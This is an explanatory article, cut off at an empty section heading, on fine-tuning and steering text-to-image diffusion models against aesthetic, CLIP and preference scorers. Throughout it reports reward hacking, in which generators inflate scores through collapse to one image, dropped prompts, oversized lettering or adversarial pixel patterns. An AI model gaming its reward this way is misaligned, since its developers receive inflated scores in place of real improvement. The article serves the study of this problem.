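# Optimizing Image Generators Against Aesthetic and CLIP Scorers, Robust and Non-Robust

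## What are image generators, image scorers and adversarial examples?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Imagen. Generators are trained on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and learn to make similar images, which are often not the ones people would pick. Developers therefore adjust the generator so that its images get higher scores from a second network, the scorer. A scorer takes an image, sometimes with its prompt, and returns a number that serves as a proxy for beauty, human preference or the match between picture and text.

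Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a scorer that rates how good an image looks on a scale from 1 to 10. Their prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The pictures improved at first, but later the generator collapsed into drawing nearly the same high-scoring picture for every prompt. Training had raised the score but left the generator useless for making pictures of 45 different animals.

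### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, the dominant type of image generator. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that training adds noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. Each training step mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 to $T$ and $x_T$ is almost entirely noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and $t$, and is trained to predict the noise.

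To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image. Subtracting that prediction gives a rough estimate of the finished picture,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t},$$

and the sampler then mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before to get $x_{t-1}$. Clark and colleagues used 50 such steps.

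Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, because that takes much less computation than working on pixels. A separate network, the decoder, turns the last latent into pixels. Scorers work on pixels, so a signal from the scorer has to go back through the decoder to reach the generator.

### CLIP and the scorers built on it

Most scorers rest on CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two halves. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair point apart. The CLIP score of an image $x$ and a text $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

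$$\text{CLIP}(x,c) = \frac{E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{txt}}(c)\rVert}.$$

It measures how well picture and text match, and only indirectly whether anyone would like the picture.

The scorer in the animal experiment was the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a linear model that multiplies each number in CLIP's image embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights were learned from people's ratings in answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, some of which fitted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear model because he judged by eye that it ranked web images in a more appealing order.

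*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of the 428,632 training images are photographs from an online photography contest, with a median of 201 ratings each. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the remaining 6%. The median image in both smaller sets has a single rating. (Schuhmann counts 176,000 and 15,000 images in these sets, while the paper counts 146,372 and 26,730.) The contest voters also answered a different question from the other raters, because they judged photographs against a competition's theme. The predictor strongly favours realistic landscapes, city views and portraits. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, but to only one of 762 Picassos. Because the predictor does not take the prompt as input, a picture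 gets the same score whether or not it fits the prompt.

Preference scorers are trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. To build HPSv2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 annotators without special training in art and collected 798,090 pairwise choices. The choices covered 433,760 images from nine generators and a set of ordinary photographs. The team then retrained the later layers of CLIP on those choices.

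PickScore is also a retrained CLIP, but its data come from volunteers. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application in which a user writes a prompt, gets two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The version of the data used to train PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. ImageReward is built on BLIP, another network that links images and text, and its data come from paid, trained annotators. They ranked several images per prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ImageReward*).

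All three take the prompt as input, and all three train in essentially the same way. If $s(c,x)$ is the score, the predicted probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{s(c,x_1)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)} + e^{s(c,x_2)}},$$

and training changes the weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between two scores for one prompt enters the formula. The data therefore fix how images of the kind the annotators saw rank against one another. They do not fix the score of an image unlike any of those, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

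Wu and colleagues tested how often each scorer picks the image that people preferred, on their own test set and on ImageReward's.

| Scorer | Built on | Takes the prompt | Wu and colleagues' test set | ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | yes | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP, image half only | no | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | 74.0% | 65.1% |
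| PickScore | CLIP | yes | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| One person against another | | yes | 78.1% | 65.3% |

HPSv2 has an advantage in the fourth column because Wu and colleagues tuned its training settings for accuracy on that same test set. The aesthetic predictor's 76.8% is more surprising, since it ignores the prompt and still comes close to the rate at which two people agree. On Kirstain and colleagues' data, the predictor scored only 56.8%, the same as random guessing under their rule for ties. A likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues' test images come from generators of very uneven quality, so some pairs can be judged on looks alone. Their annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing an image from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, with one from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65% of the time when both images came from versions of Stable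 Diffusion.

In tests on photographs and on images from generators that were not trained against the scorer, the best of these scorers predict human choices about as well as another person does.

### Input gradients and adversarial examples

All the scorers above are differentiable, which means that calculus gives more than the score itself. For an image $x$ one can compute the input gradient $\nabla_x r(x,c)$, where $r$ is the score. It has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and the entry tells how fast the score would rise if that value went up. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the score by roughly the sum of the products of gradient and change:

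$$r(x+\delta, c) \approx r(x,c) + \nabla_x r(x,c)\cdot\delta.$$

A differentiable scorer provides both a score and a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise that score. Without the gradient, training has to rely on generating many images and reinforcing those that score well, as reinforcement learning does. Clark and colleagues used the gradient and raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method.

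The same gradient can be used to raise a score without improving the picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, a usual input size for CLIP, holds 150,528 values. Suppose that moving any one of them by 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step a standard image file allows, changes the score by only 0.00002 points. If every value moves by that step in the direction that raises the score, the formula above predicts a gain of about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and nobody would see the difference. Real networks are not linear, and the prediction holds only for small steps, but the example shows how tiny changes to many values can add up.

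An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly, often invisibly, from an ordinary one but produces a very different output from the network. The term arose with classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category, where a small change can turn a correct label into an absurd one. To define "slightly", researchers set a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ and allow only changes $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. The size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ may be the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

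Generators can produce something similar to adversarial examples. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a standard classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues call the results diffusion adversarial examples, though this stretches the definition, because the changes are visible and are limited only by what the fine-tuned generator can draw, rather than by a radius.

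Adversarial training is the usual defence. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the error $L$ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst nearby versions of those images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $y$ is the right answer, such as a category or a recorded human choice. The inner maximum takes one training image and searches within the radius for the change that makes the network's output most wrong, usually by following the input gradient for a few steps. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the changed image right. Training alternates between the two. When this works, it produces a robust model, whose output moves little under any small change to the image.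 The model's input gradients also tend to show features that people associate with the target, a property called perceptually aligned gradients.

This kind of robustness training covers only a small neighbourhood around each training image and doesn't guarantee robustness outside it. Optimization can push a generator's images outside these neighbourhoods, so a scorer that is robust by this definition isn't necessarily safe to optimize against.

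### Reward hacking

A scorer used in training is usually called a reward model. The outcome of the animal experiment is an example of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality people see in the images stays the same or falls. Definitions differ slightly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a rising score without a real improvement in the images, while *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) requires that people judge the images to be worse. Both definitions need two separate measurements, one from the scorer and one from human viewers.

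Human evaluation is expensive, so many studies use other scorers instead. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the typical sign of reward hacking as a rise in the optimized score, for instance a later version of HPSv2, while other scores and the visible quality get worse. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked the result with PickScore, which they call an approximate measure. It is approximate because, as the table shows, HPSv2 and PickScore are both retrained versions of the same large CLIP variant. They may well share weaknesses, and a flaw that raises both scores will not show up as a disagreement. A fall in the second score is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the images got better.

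*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, in which the content of the images becomes unrecognizable, from diversity collapse, in which the images come to resemble one another. The animal generator showed diversity collapse. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect it, because each image may look pleasant on its own.

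Scores that match people's judgments of ordinary images stop matching them once a generator is trained to increase those scores. Why do high scores stop indicating good images, and would a robust scorer prevent this?

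## How is a scorer used to steer an image generator?

Developers can use a scorer's input gradient to change the pixels, the half-finished images inside the sampler, the sampler's starting noise, or the generator's weights. Whatever they leave fixed limits which images the search can reach.

### Changing the pixels

Gradient ascent on pixels needs no generator at all. It starts from any image, even random noise, and repeats the update

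$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x r(x,c),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Nothing in this formula refers to what real pictures look like, so with an ordinary scorer the result is usually closer to an adversarial example than to a picture of the subject. Robust classifiers are an exception. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, cite a 2019 experiment in which Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier as an image generator on its own.

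Other methods leave the drawing to a trained generator and use the scorer only to influence it.

### Guidance during sampling

Dhariwal and Nichol worked with diffusion models trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into categories such as dog breeds. At every sampling step such a model supplies a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$, and the sampler draws the next, slightly less noisy image from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. To steer towards a category $y$, Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier that estimates the probability $p(y \mid x_t)$ that a noisy image $x_t$ shows that category. Classifier guidance shifts the mean before the sampler draws:

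$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the push.

The formula (with $s=1$) comes from multiplying the two networks' probabilities, or equivalently adding their logarithms, to favour images that are likely under both. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a downward parabola centred on $\mu$. If the sampler takes small steps, $\log p(y \mid x_t)$ is almost a straight line over the range a step is likely to cover. Adding a straight line moves the parabola's centre by $\Sigma$ times the line's slope, without changing its width.

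If the diffusion model gives one colour value of one pixel a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), and the classifier's gradient there is 2, then with $s=1$ the new mean is $0.40 + 1 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 0.42$, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. With $s=10$ the new mean is 0.60, a shift of two standard deviations. The same calculation is applied to every other value in the image and repeated at each later step. Between shifts, the diffusion model keeps denoising, which pulls the picture back towards the kind of image it learned from.

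A larger scale also changes the target distribution. Multiplying the gradient of $\log p$ by $s$ gives the gradient of $\log p^s$. With $s=1$, an image that the classifier rates at 0.5 has twice the weight of one rated at 0.25. With $s=10$, it has 1,024 times the weight, so the sampler concentrates on the few images that the classifier rates highest.

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect with FID and recall. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an Inception classifier, so lower is better. Recall is roughly the share of real images that the generator's output covers.

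| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the category | none | 26.21 | 0.63 |
| Not told the category | 1 | 33.03 | 0.65 |
| Not told the category | 10 | 12.00 | 0.44 |
| Told the category | none | 10.94 | 0.63 |
| Told the category | 1 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| Told the category | 10 | 9.11 | 0.32 |

A generator that already receives the category needs only weak guidance, and stronger guidance makes its FID worse. For the generator that does not receive the category, a scale of 1 was too weak. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended category, but they did not look like it. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did show the category. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans are more wary in *Classifier-Free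 Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They note that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on a classifier, and they ask whether it does well on FID partly because FID itself relies on a classifier.

### Guidance with CLIP

To steer with a text instead of a category, one can replace the classifier's log-probability with CLIP's match between image and text. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, did this with a diffusion model of 3.5 billion parameters:

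$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(E_{\text{img}}(x_t)\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(c)\big).$$

They compared CLIP guidance with Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance, which uses no scorer in spite of its name. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big).$$

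CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples for CLIP, so they collected 1,000 human comparisons for realism and 1,000 for match with the caption, using the best guidance scale for each method. The resulting Elo ratings imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for caption match. They would prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69% of the time for caption match, but only 52% for realism.

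The CLIP score therefore ranked the two methods in the opposite order from the human ratings. This fits the suspicion about adversarial examples, although the ratings do not show whether the cause was invisible pixel patterns or visible flaws. Computing the score with a different CLIP network from the one that supplied the gradients did not expose the problem.

### Noisy and blurred inputs

One practical difficulty with guidance is that it applies the scorer before the image is finished. Early in sampling, the image is mostly noise. For instance, when $\alpha_t = 0.1$, $\sigma_t$ is about 0.995, so $x_t$ is the clean image scaled by 0.1 plus noise scaled by 0.995. The public CLIP models and the preference scorers were trained on clean images, so their scores and gradients on such noisy inputs are not very meaningful.

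Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images with the same noise levels that the diffusion model uses. Nichol and colleagues did the same with CLIP, which meant training a new one for 390,000 steps with about 32,000 image-text pairs each, or more than 12 billion pairs counting repeats. Others had guided diffusion models with the public CLIP using tricks such as data augmentation, but Nichol and colleagues got better results from their noise-trained version. The drawback is the extra training, since anyone who wanted to guide with HPSv2 or the aesthetic predictor in this way would first have to retrain it.

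Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, keep the scorer as it is and change its input. Their method scores $\hat{x}_0$, the estimate of the finished picture that the sampler computes at every step anyway, and corrects the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t} r(\hat{x}_0, c).$$

The minus sign is needed because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from that prediction moves the image toward a higher score. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the scorer and the diffusion model, and for Stable Diffusion through the decoder as well. For CLIP, Bansal and colleagues set $s(t) = 10\sigma_t$ and repeated each noise level eight times, adding fresh noise after each pass so that the diffusion model could repair damage from the guidance. They gave Stable Diffusion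 an empty prompt, so the text influenced the image only through CLIP. Judging by example images, they found the results comparable to Stable Diffusion's when it was given the prompt directly.

The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is free of noise, but early on it is blurry, because many different pictures are compatible with the same noisy image and the network's best guess is something like their average. Clark and colleagues object that these blurry images are also unlike the scorer's training data. When Bansal and colleagues raised the strength, the image left the region of natural pictures faster than the diffusion model could bring it back. For complex scorers, they sometimes found no strength that gave both realism and a good match.

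They also offer a stronger version, backward guidance, which searches for a change $\Delta$ that makes $\hat{x}_0+\Delta$ score as high as possible and then adjusts the noise prediction by $-(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)\Delta$. The search is gradient ascent on the pixels of the estimate, with only the remaining denoising steps to keep the result looking natural. They left backward guidance out of their Stable Diffusion experiments because the version above already gave good images.

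### Optimizing the starting noise

If the sampler adds no randomness along the way, the starting noise $x_T$ and the prompt determine the picture completely. One can then treat the noise as the thing to optimize:

$$\max_{x_T}\ r\big(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\,c\big).$$

Wallace and colleagues introduce a method called DOODL in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023). Each round generates a complete image, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the decoder and all the sampling steps to adjust the starting noise, so the scorer always receives a finished image. Computing such a gradient normally requires keeping every step's intermediate results in memory, but DOODL uses an invertible sampler, which can reconstruct each earlier state from the later one. Wallace and colleagues report that DOODL beat ordinary guidance in human and automatic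 evaluations, including tests with CLIP on difficult prompts and with an aesthetic scorer.

This search has less freedom than guidance because it can only find pictures that the unchanged generator draws from some noise. The optimizer can still make the noise unusual. Random noise with many values has a nearly constant length, so stretching it would give the generator a starting point unlike any from its training. Clark and colleagues, who reimplemented DOODL for comparison, followed Wallace and colleagues in rescaling the noise after every update. They used 20 updates per image, which made generation about 60 times slower than ordinary sampling. The optimization must also be repeated for every new picture.

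Noise optimization takes less computation with one-step generators. *ReNO* (2024) applies it to models such as SDXL-Turbo, which turn noise into an image in a single pass, so the gradient passes through one network call instead of dozens. With 10 to 50 updates against scorers such as ImageReward, an image takes 20 to 50 seconds. Results on T2I-CompBench and GenEval, two benchmarks for how well images follow their prompts, rose by more than 20% in some cases, and user studies also showed improvement. These results are better evidence of improved images than a rise in the optimized score would be.

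### Fine-tuning the weights

Reward fine-tuning pays the cost once, during training, and afterwards the generator is as fast as before. It also gives up the protection of a frozen generator, since the set of pictures that the generator can draw now changes. The aim is to raise the average score over prompts and starting noise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(\text{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c)\big].$$

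DRaFT, the method Clark and colleagues applied to the 45 animals, follows the gradient of this quantity. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Pick a prompt $c$ and draw random noise $x_T$.
2. For $t = T, \dots, 1$, compute the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ and then the next state $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$.
3. Decode the final state into an image and compute its score.
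4. Work backwards through the scorer, the decoder and the sampling steps to get $g = \nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)$, the effect of each weight on the score.
5. Update the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g$.

Clark and colleagues print the last line with a minus sign, which would lower the score. They say they aim to maximize the score, so the update has to add the gradient.

Two techniques keep memory use manageable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that computes $W_0x$ becomes $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an inner dimension of 8 reduces the number of trained weights from a million to 16,000. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input of each sampling step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues,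 2023) uses both techniques to send the gradient through the whole sampling process. Lamba and colleagues describe it as a parallel development and mention rewards such as one for drawing exactly two of something.

Clark and colleagues then found that training worked better without the full backward pass. DRaFT-K generates the whole image but sends the gradient back through only the last K steps, treating everything earlier as fixed. DRaFT-LV uses K = 1 but computes more than one gradient per image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again, scores the result, and adds the new gradient to the first. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation. ReFL, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops sampling at a random point near the end, scores the estimate $\hat{x}_0$,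 and passes the gradient through only that prediction. If the stopping point is always the last step, ReFL is the same as DRaFT-1.

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise HPSv2 with each method, using 10,000 training steps, and measured HPSv2 on separate test prompts.

| Training | Sampling steps the gradient crosses | Mean HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, full | 50 | 0.3033 |
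| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 1, at a random point in the last 20 | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, repeated with fresh noise | 0.3536 |

Results on the aesthetic score also worsened as K rose above 10, seemingly because of the size of the gradient. Going back through K steps multiplies K matrices together, and if each one enlarges the gradient by 10%, fifty of them enlarge it by a factor of 117. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew sharply with K. Capping their size helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap, and it made almost no difference with K = 1. The gradient's direction also changed, and for K above 30 it was nearly at right angles to the one-step gradient.

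In principle, truncation is a drawback because the shortened gradient ignores how the early steps, which fix the layout, affect the score. In practice, training still changed those steps. Every step uses the same weights, so a change learned at the last step affects all of them. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained addition for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The difference became substantial only when it was on for 10 to 20 steps.

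DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.3536, far above what ordinary generators reach. On the same prompts, SDXL 0.9, a newer and larger model, scored 0.2773, and the best of the other untuned generators in the comparison scored 0.2786. HPSv2 was trained on human choices among images from ordinary generators, so nobody has checked it against people at scores this high. A model that Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead reached only 0.2875 on HPSv2, a much smaller gain over the starting value.

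Some of the improvement was real. After training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which Stable Diffusion did less than half the time. To limit reward hacking, Clark and colleagues scaled the LoRA to 0.75 strength for the pictures they show from this model.

### Learning from the score alone

Reinforcement learning can fine-tune a generator without any gradient from the scorer. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats sampling as a series of random choices. It generates images, scores them, and makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely:

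$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

This formula uses the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, and the scorer contributes only a single number per image. The scorer can therefore be anything that returns a number, including a person or a program that cannot be differentiated. DRaFT needs a scorer that can be differentiated. To reward images that change little under JPEG compression and decompression, Clark and colleagues had to rewrite both algorithms in a differentiable form.

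DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, needs many more images than DRaFT. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT improved the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster. They compared it with corrected results from the DDPO team, because the original paper's code for the aesthetic score had a bug. The corrected DDPO run reached 7.4 on the ten-point scale after 50,000 calls to the scorer. If the ratio refers to such calls, DRaFT would need about 250 to reach the same score.

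Score-only training nevertheless became the busier line of research. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on Flow-GRPO, which adapted a technique from language-model training. It generates a group of images for the same prompt and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

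Four images for the same prompt that score 5, 6, 6 and 7 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the choices behind the last image more likely and those behind the first less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. The calculation uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, which are also all that preference data determine. But because these differences are divided by their standard deviation, scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.01 and 6.02 give the same advantages, so a difference that may be pure noise in the scorer changes the generator as much as a large one.

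Flow-GRPO was designed for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the image should move from noise towards a picture. The usual sampler follows this velocity without randomness, so reinforcement learning has no alternative steps to compare. Flow-GRPO adds a little random noise at each step, chosen so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. When an image scores well, training shifts the predicted velocity towards the random deviations that produced it.

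The score is still computed only at the end, and the basic method credits every step equally, whether it set the composition or refined a texture. DenseGRPO, a follow-up, scores the estimated finished picture at each step and credits the step with the change in score. That raised PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1, but the scorer has to work on rough estimates, which is also a problem with guidance. Euphonium, another follow-up, combines guidance with reinforcement learning by adding the gradient of a scorer to the sampling steps during training.

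Whether a robust scorer would help depends on the method. Guidance, noise optimization and DRaFT all follow the scorer's input gradient, so a scorer with more meaningful gradients could improve them directly. DDPO and Flow-GRPO never compute that gradient, so a robust scorer would help them only if its scores were better. Random variation within a group of images is unlikely to produce the precise pixel patterns that gradient ascent finds, but training can still reward any visible feature that the scorer overrates.

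The base models have also changed. Clark and colleagues' 2023 results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, sampled in 50 steps. Their finding that the gradient should pass through no more than about 10 steps may not carry over to generators with other designs or fewer steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a common starting point in the 2025 and 2026 work that Liu and colleagues survey. DanceGRPO, a 2025 method that Lamba and colleagues describe, covers Stable Diffusion, the image model FLUX and the video models HunyuanVideo and SkyReel-I2V. Gradient-based training also continues with LaSRO, a 2025 method that targets generators needing only two steps and trains a differentiable substitute for scorers that have no usable gradient.

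## What happens to the images when the score is pushed too far?

Over-optimized images go wrong in four ways. The generator may draw nearly the same picture, or use the same style, every time. It may stop following the prompt. It may draw malformed subjects, such as a person with extra limbs. It may also fill the picture with fine, noise-like texture that people do not read as content. One training run often produces more than one of these failures.

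### Collapse to one image or one style

In the animal experiment, Clark and colleagues saw the collapse with both ReFL and DRaFT, in runs of 2,000 updates with four images each. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the average score is highest if the generator finds one picture that scores very well and draws it for all 45 animal names.

They tried two ways of keeping the images varied. The first was dropout, which switches off a random part of a network at each pass, so that an image has to score well with many thinned-out versions of the predictor. The generator collapsed even with 95% dropout. The second was an extra reward for differences between images in the same batch. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they compared the first image with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. They measured difference with either Euclidean distance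 or LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look from the internal features of a neural network. Neither measure gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch more varied, but the aesthetic score fell and the images became overly stylized.

The collapse also happens without the scorer's gradient. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, trained the same base model on the same 45 animal names against the same predictor with DDPO, which uses only the scores. After 250 epochs of 512 scored images each, or 128,000 in all, the generator ignored the prompts and drew similar pictures for every animal. Their own method, PRDP, adds a KL penalty. With a weak penalty, it also collapsed and reached even higher aesthetic scores than DDPO. With a much stronger penalty, it kept the animals distinct and still improved on the base model's aesthetic score.

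Both methods did much better in a shorter run with scorers that take the prompt as input. Deng and colleagues used prompts of the form "A painting of a squirrel" and trained for 100 epochs. DDPO raised HPSv2 from 0.2855 to 0.3398, and the pictures gained more vivid colours and more detail while still showing the right animals. This run scored fewer than half as many images as the aesthetic run, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the scorer.

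Scorers that take the prompt as input can still push images towards one style. Clark and colleagues trained on the 45 animals with the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 separately, making one version for photographs and one for paintings. HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photographic pictures, and the style carried over to subjects that were not in the training prompts. Unselected samples from larger runs on HPSv2 and PickScore were less varied and less photorealistic than before training.

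Later work reports similar results with other methods. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports severe collapse even when LoRA limits how far the weights can change. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes nearly identical characters seen from very similar viewpoints after training with methods such as Flow-GRPO. *MIRA* (2025) finds that images can become oversaturated and high-contrast while scoring highly, even when gradient steps optimize only the starting noise and leave the generator's weights unchanged.

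### Loss of the prompt

In the extreme case of aesthetic collapse, the generator stops drawing the requested animal. More often, it keeps the subject but drops another part of the request. The model that Clark and colleagues trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score sometimes produced a richly detailed image when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of how the scorer contributes, an image in the wrong style that a person marks down but the reward model scores highly.

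*GDRO* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measured how people react to such changes, using the image model FLUX.1-dev trained with Flow-GRPO on two tasks. In the first, the prompt asks for certain words to appear in the picture, and the score reflects how accurately a text-recognition network reads them, with a maximum of 1.0. On 1,024 test prompts, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. It rose partly because the generator made the lettering very large and level, which the recognition network reads more easily. In one picture, a map became a giant banner with no map features left.

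The second task used GenEval prompts such as "a photo of a yellow dining table and a pink dog", with an automatic check of the objects, colours, numbers and positions. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and then to 0.89. By the end, the pictures had lost most of their detail and looked almost like flat drawings.

For the lettering task, Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four images and asked them to pick the best image in each set on three criteria. Each set had one image from the untrained FLUX.1, one from each of two stages of the Flow-GRPO run, and one from their own method, GDRO, which trains on images made in advance.

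| Generator | Score from the text-recognition network | Chosen for text accuracy | Chosen for match with the prompt | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Tie among the trained generators | | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

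People usually saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained generators, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 was barely noticeable to them. Over the same 240 steps, Flow-GRPO's share of the votes for quality and for match with the prompt fell by about half. Twenty sets of images is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues have an interest in GDRO doing well, but the decline between two stages of the Flow-GRPO run does not depend on how good GDRO is.

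### Malformed and implausible content

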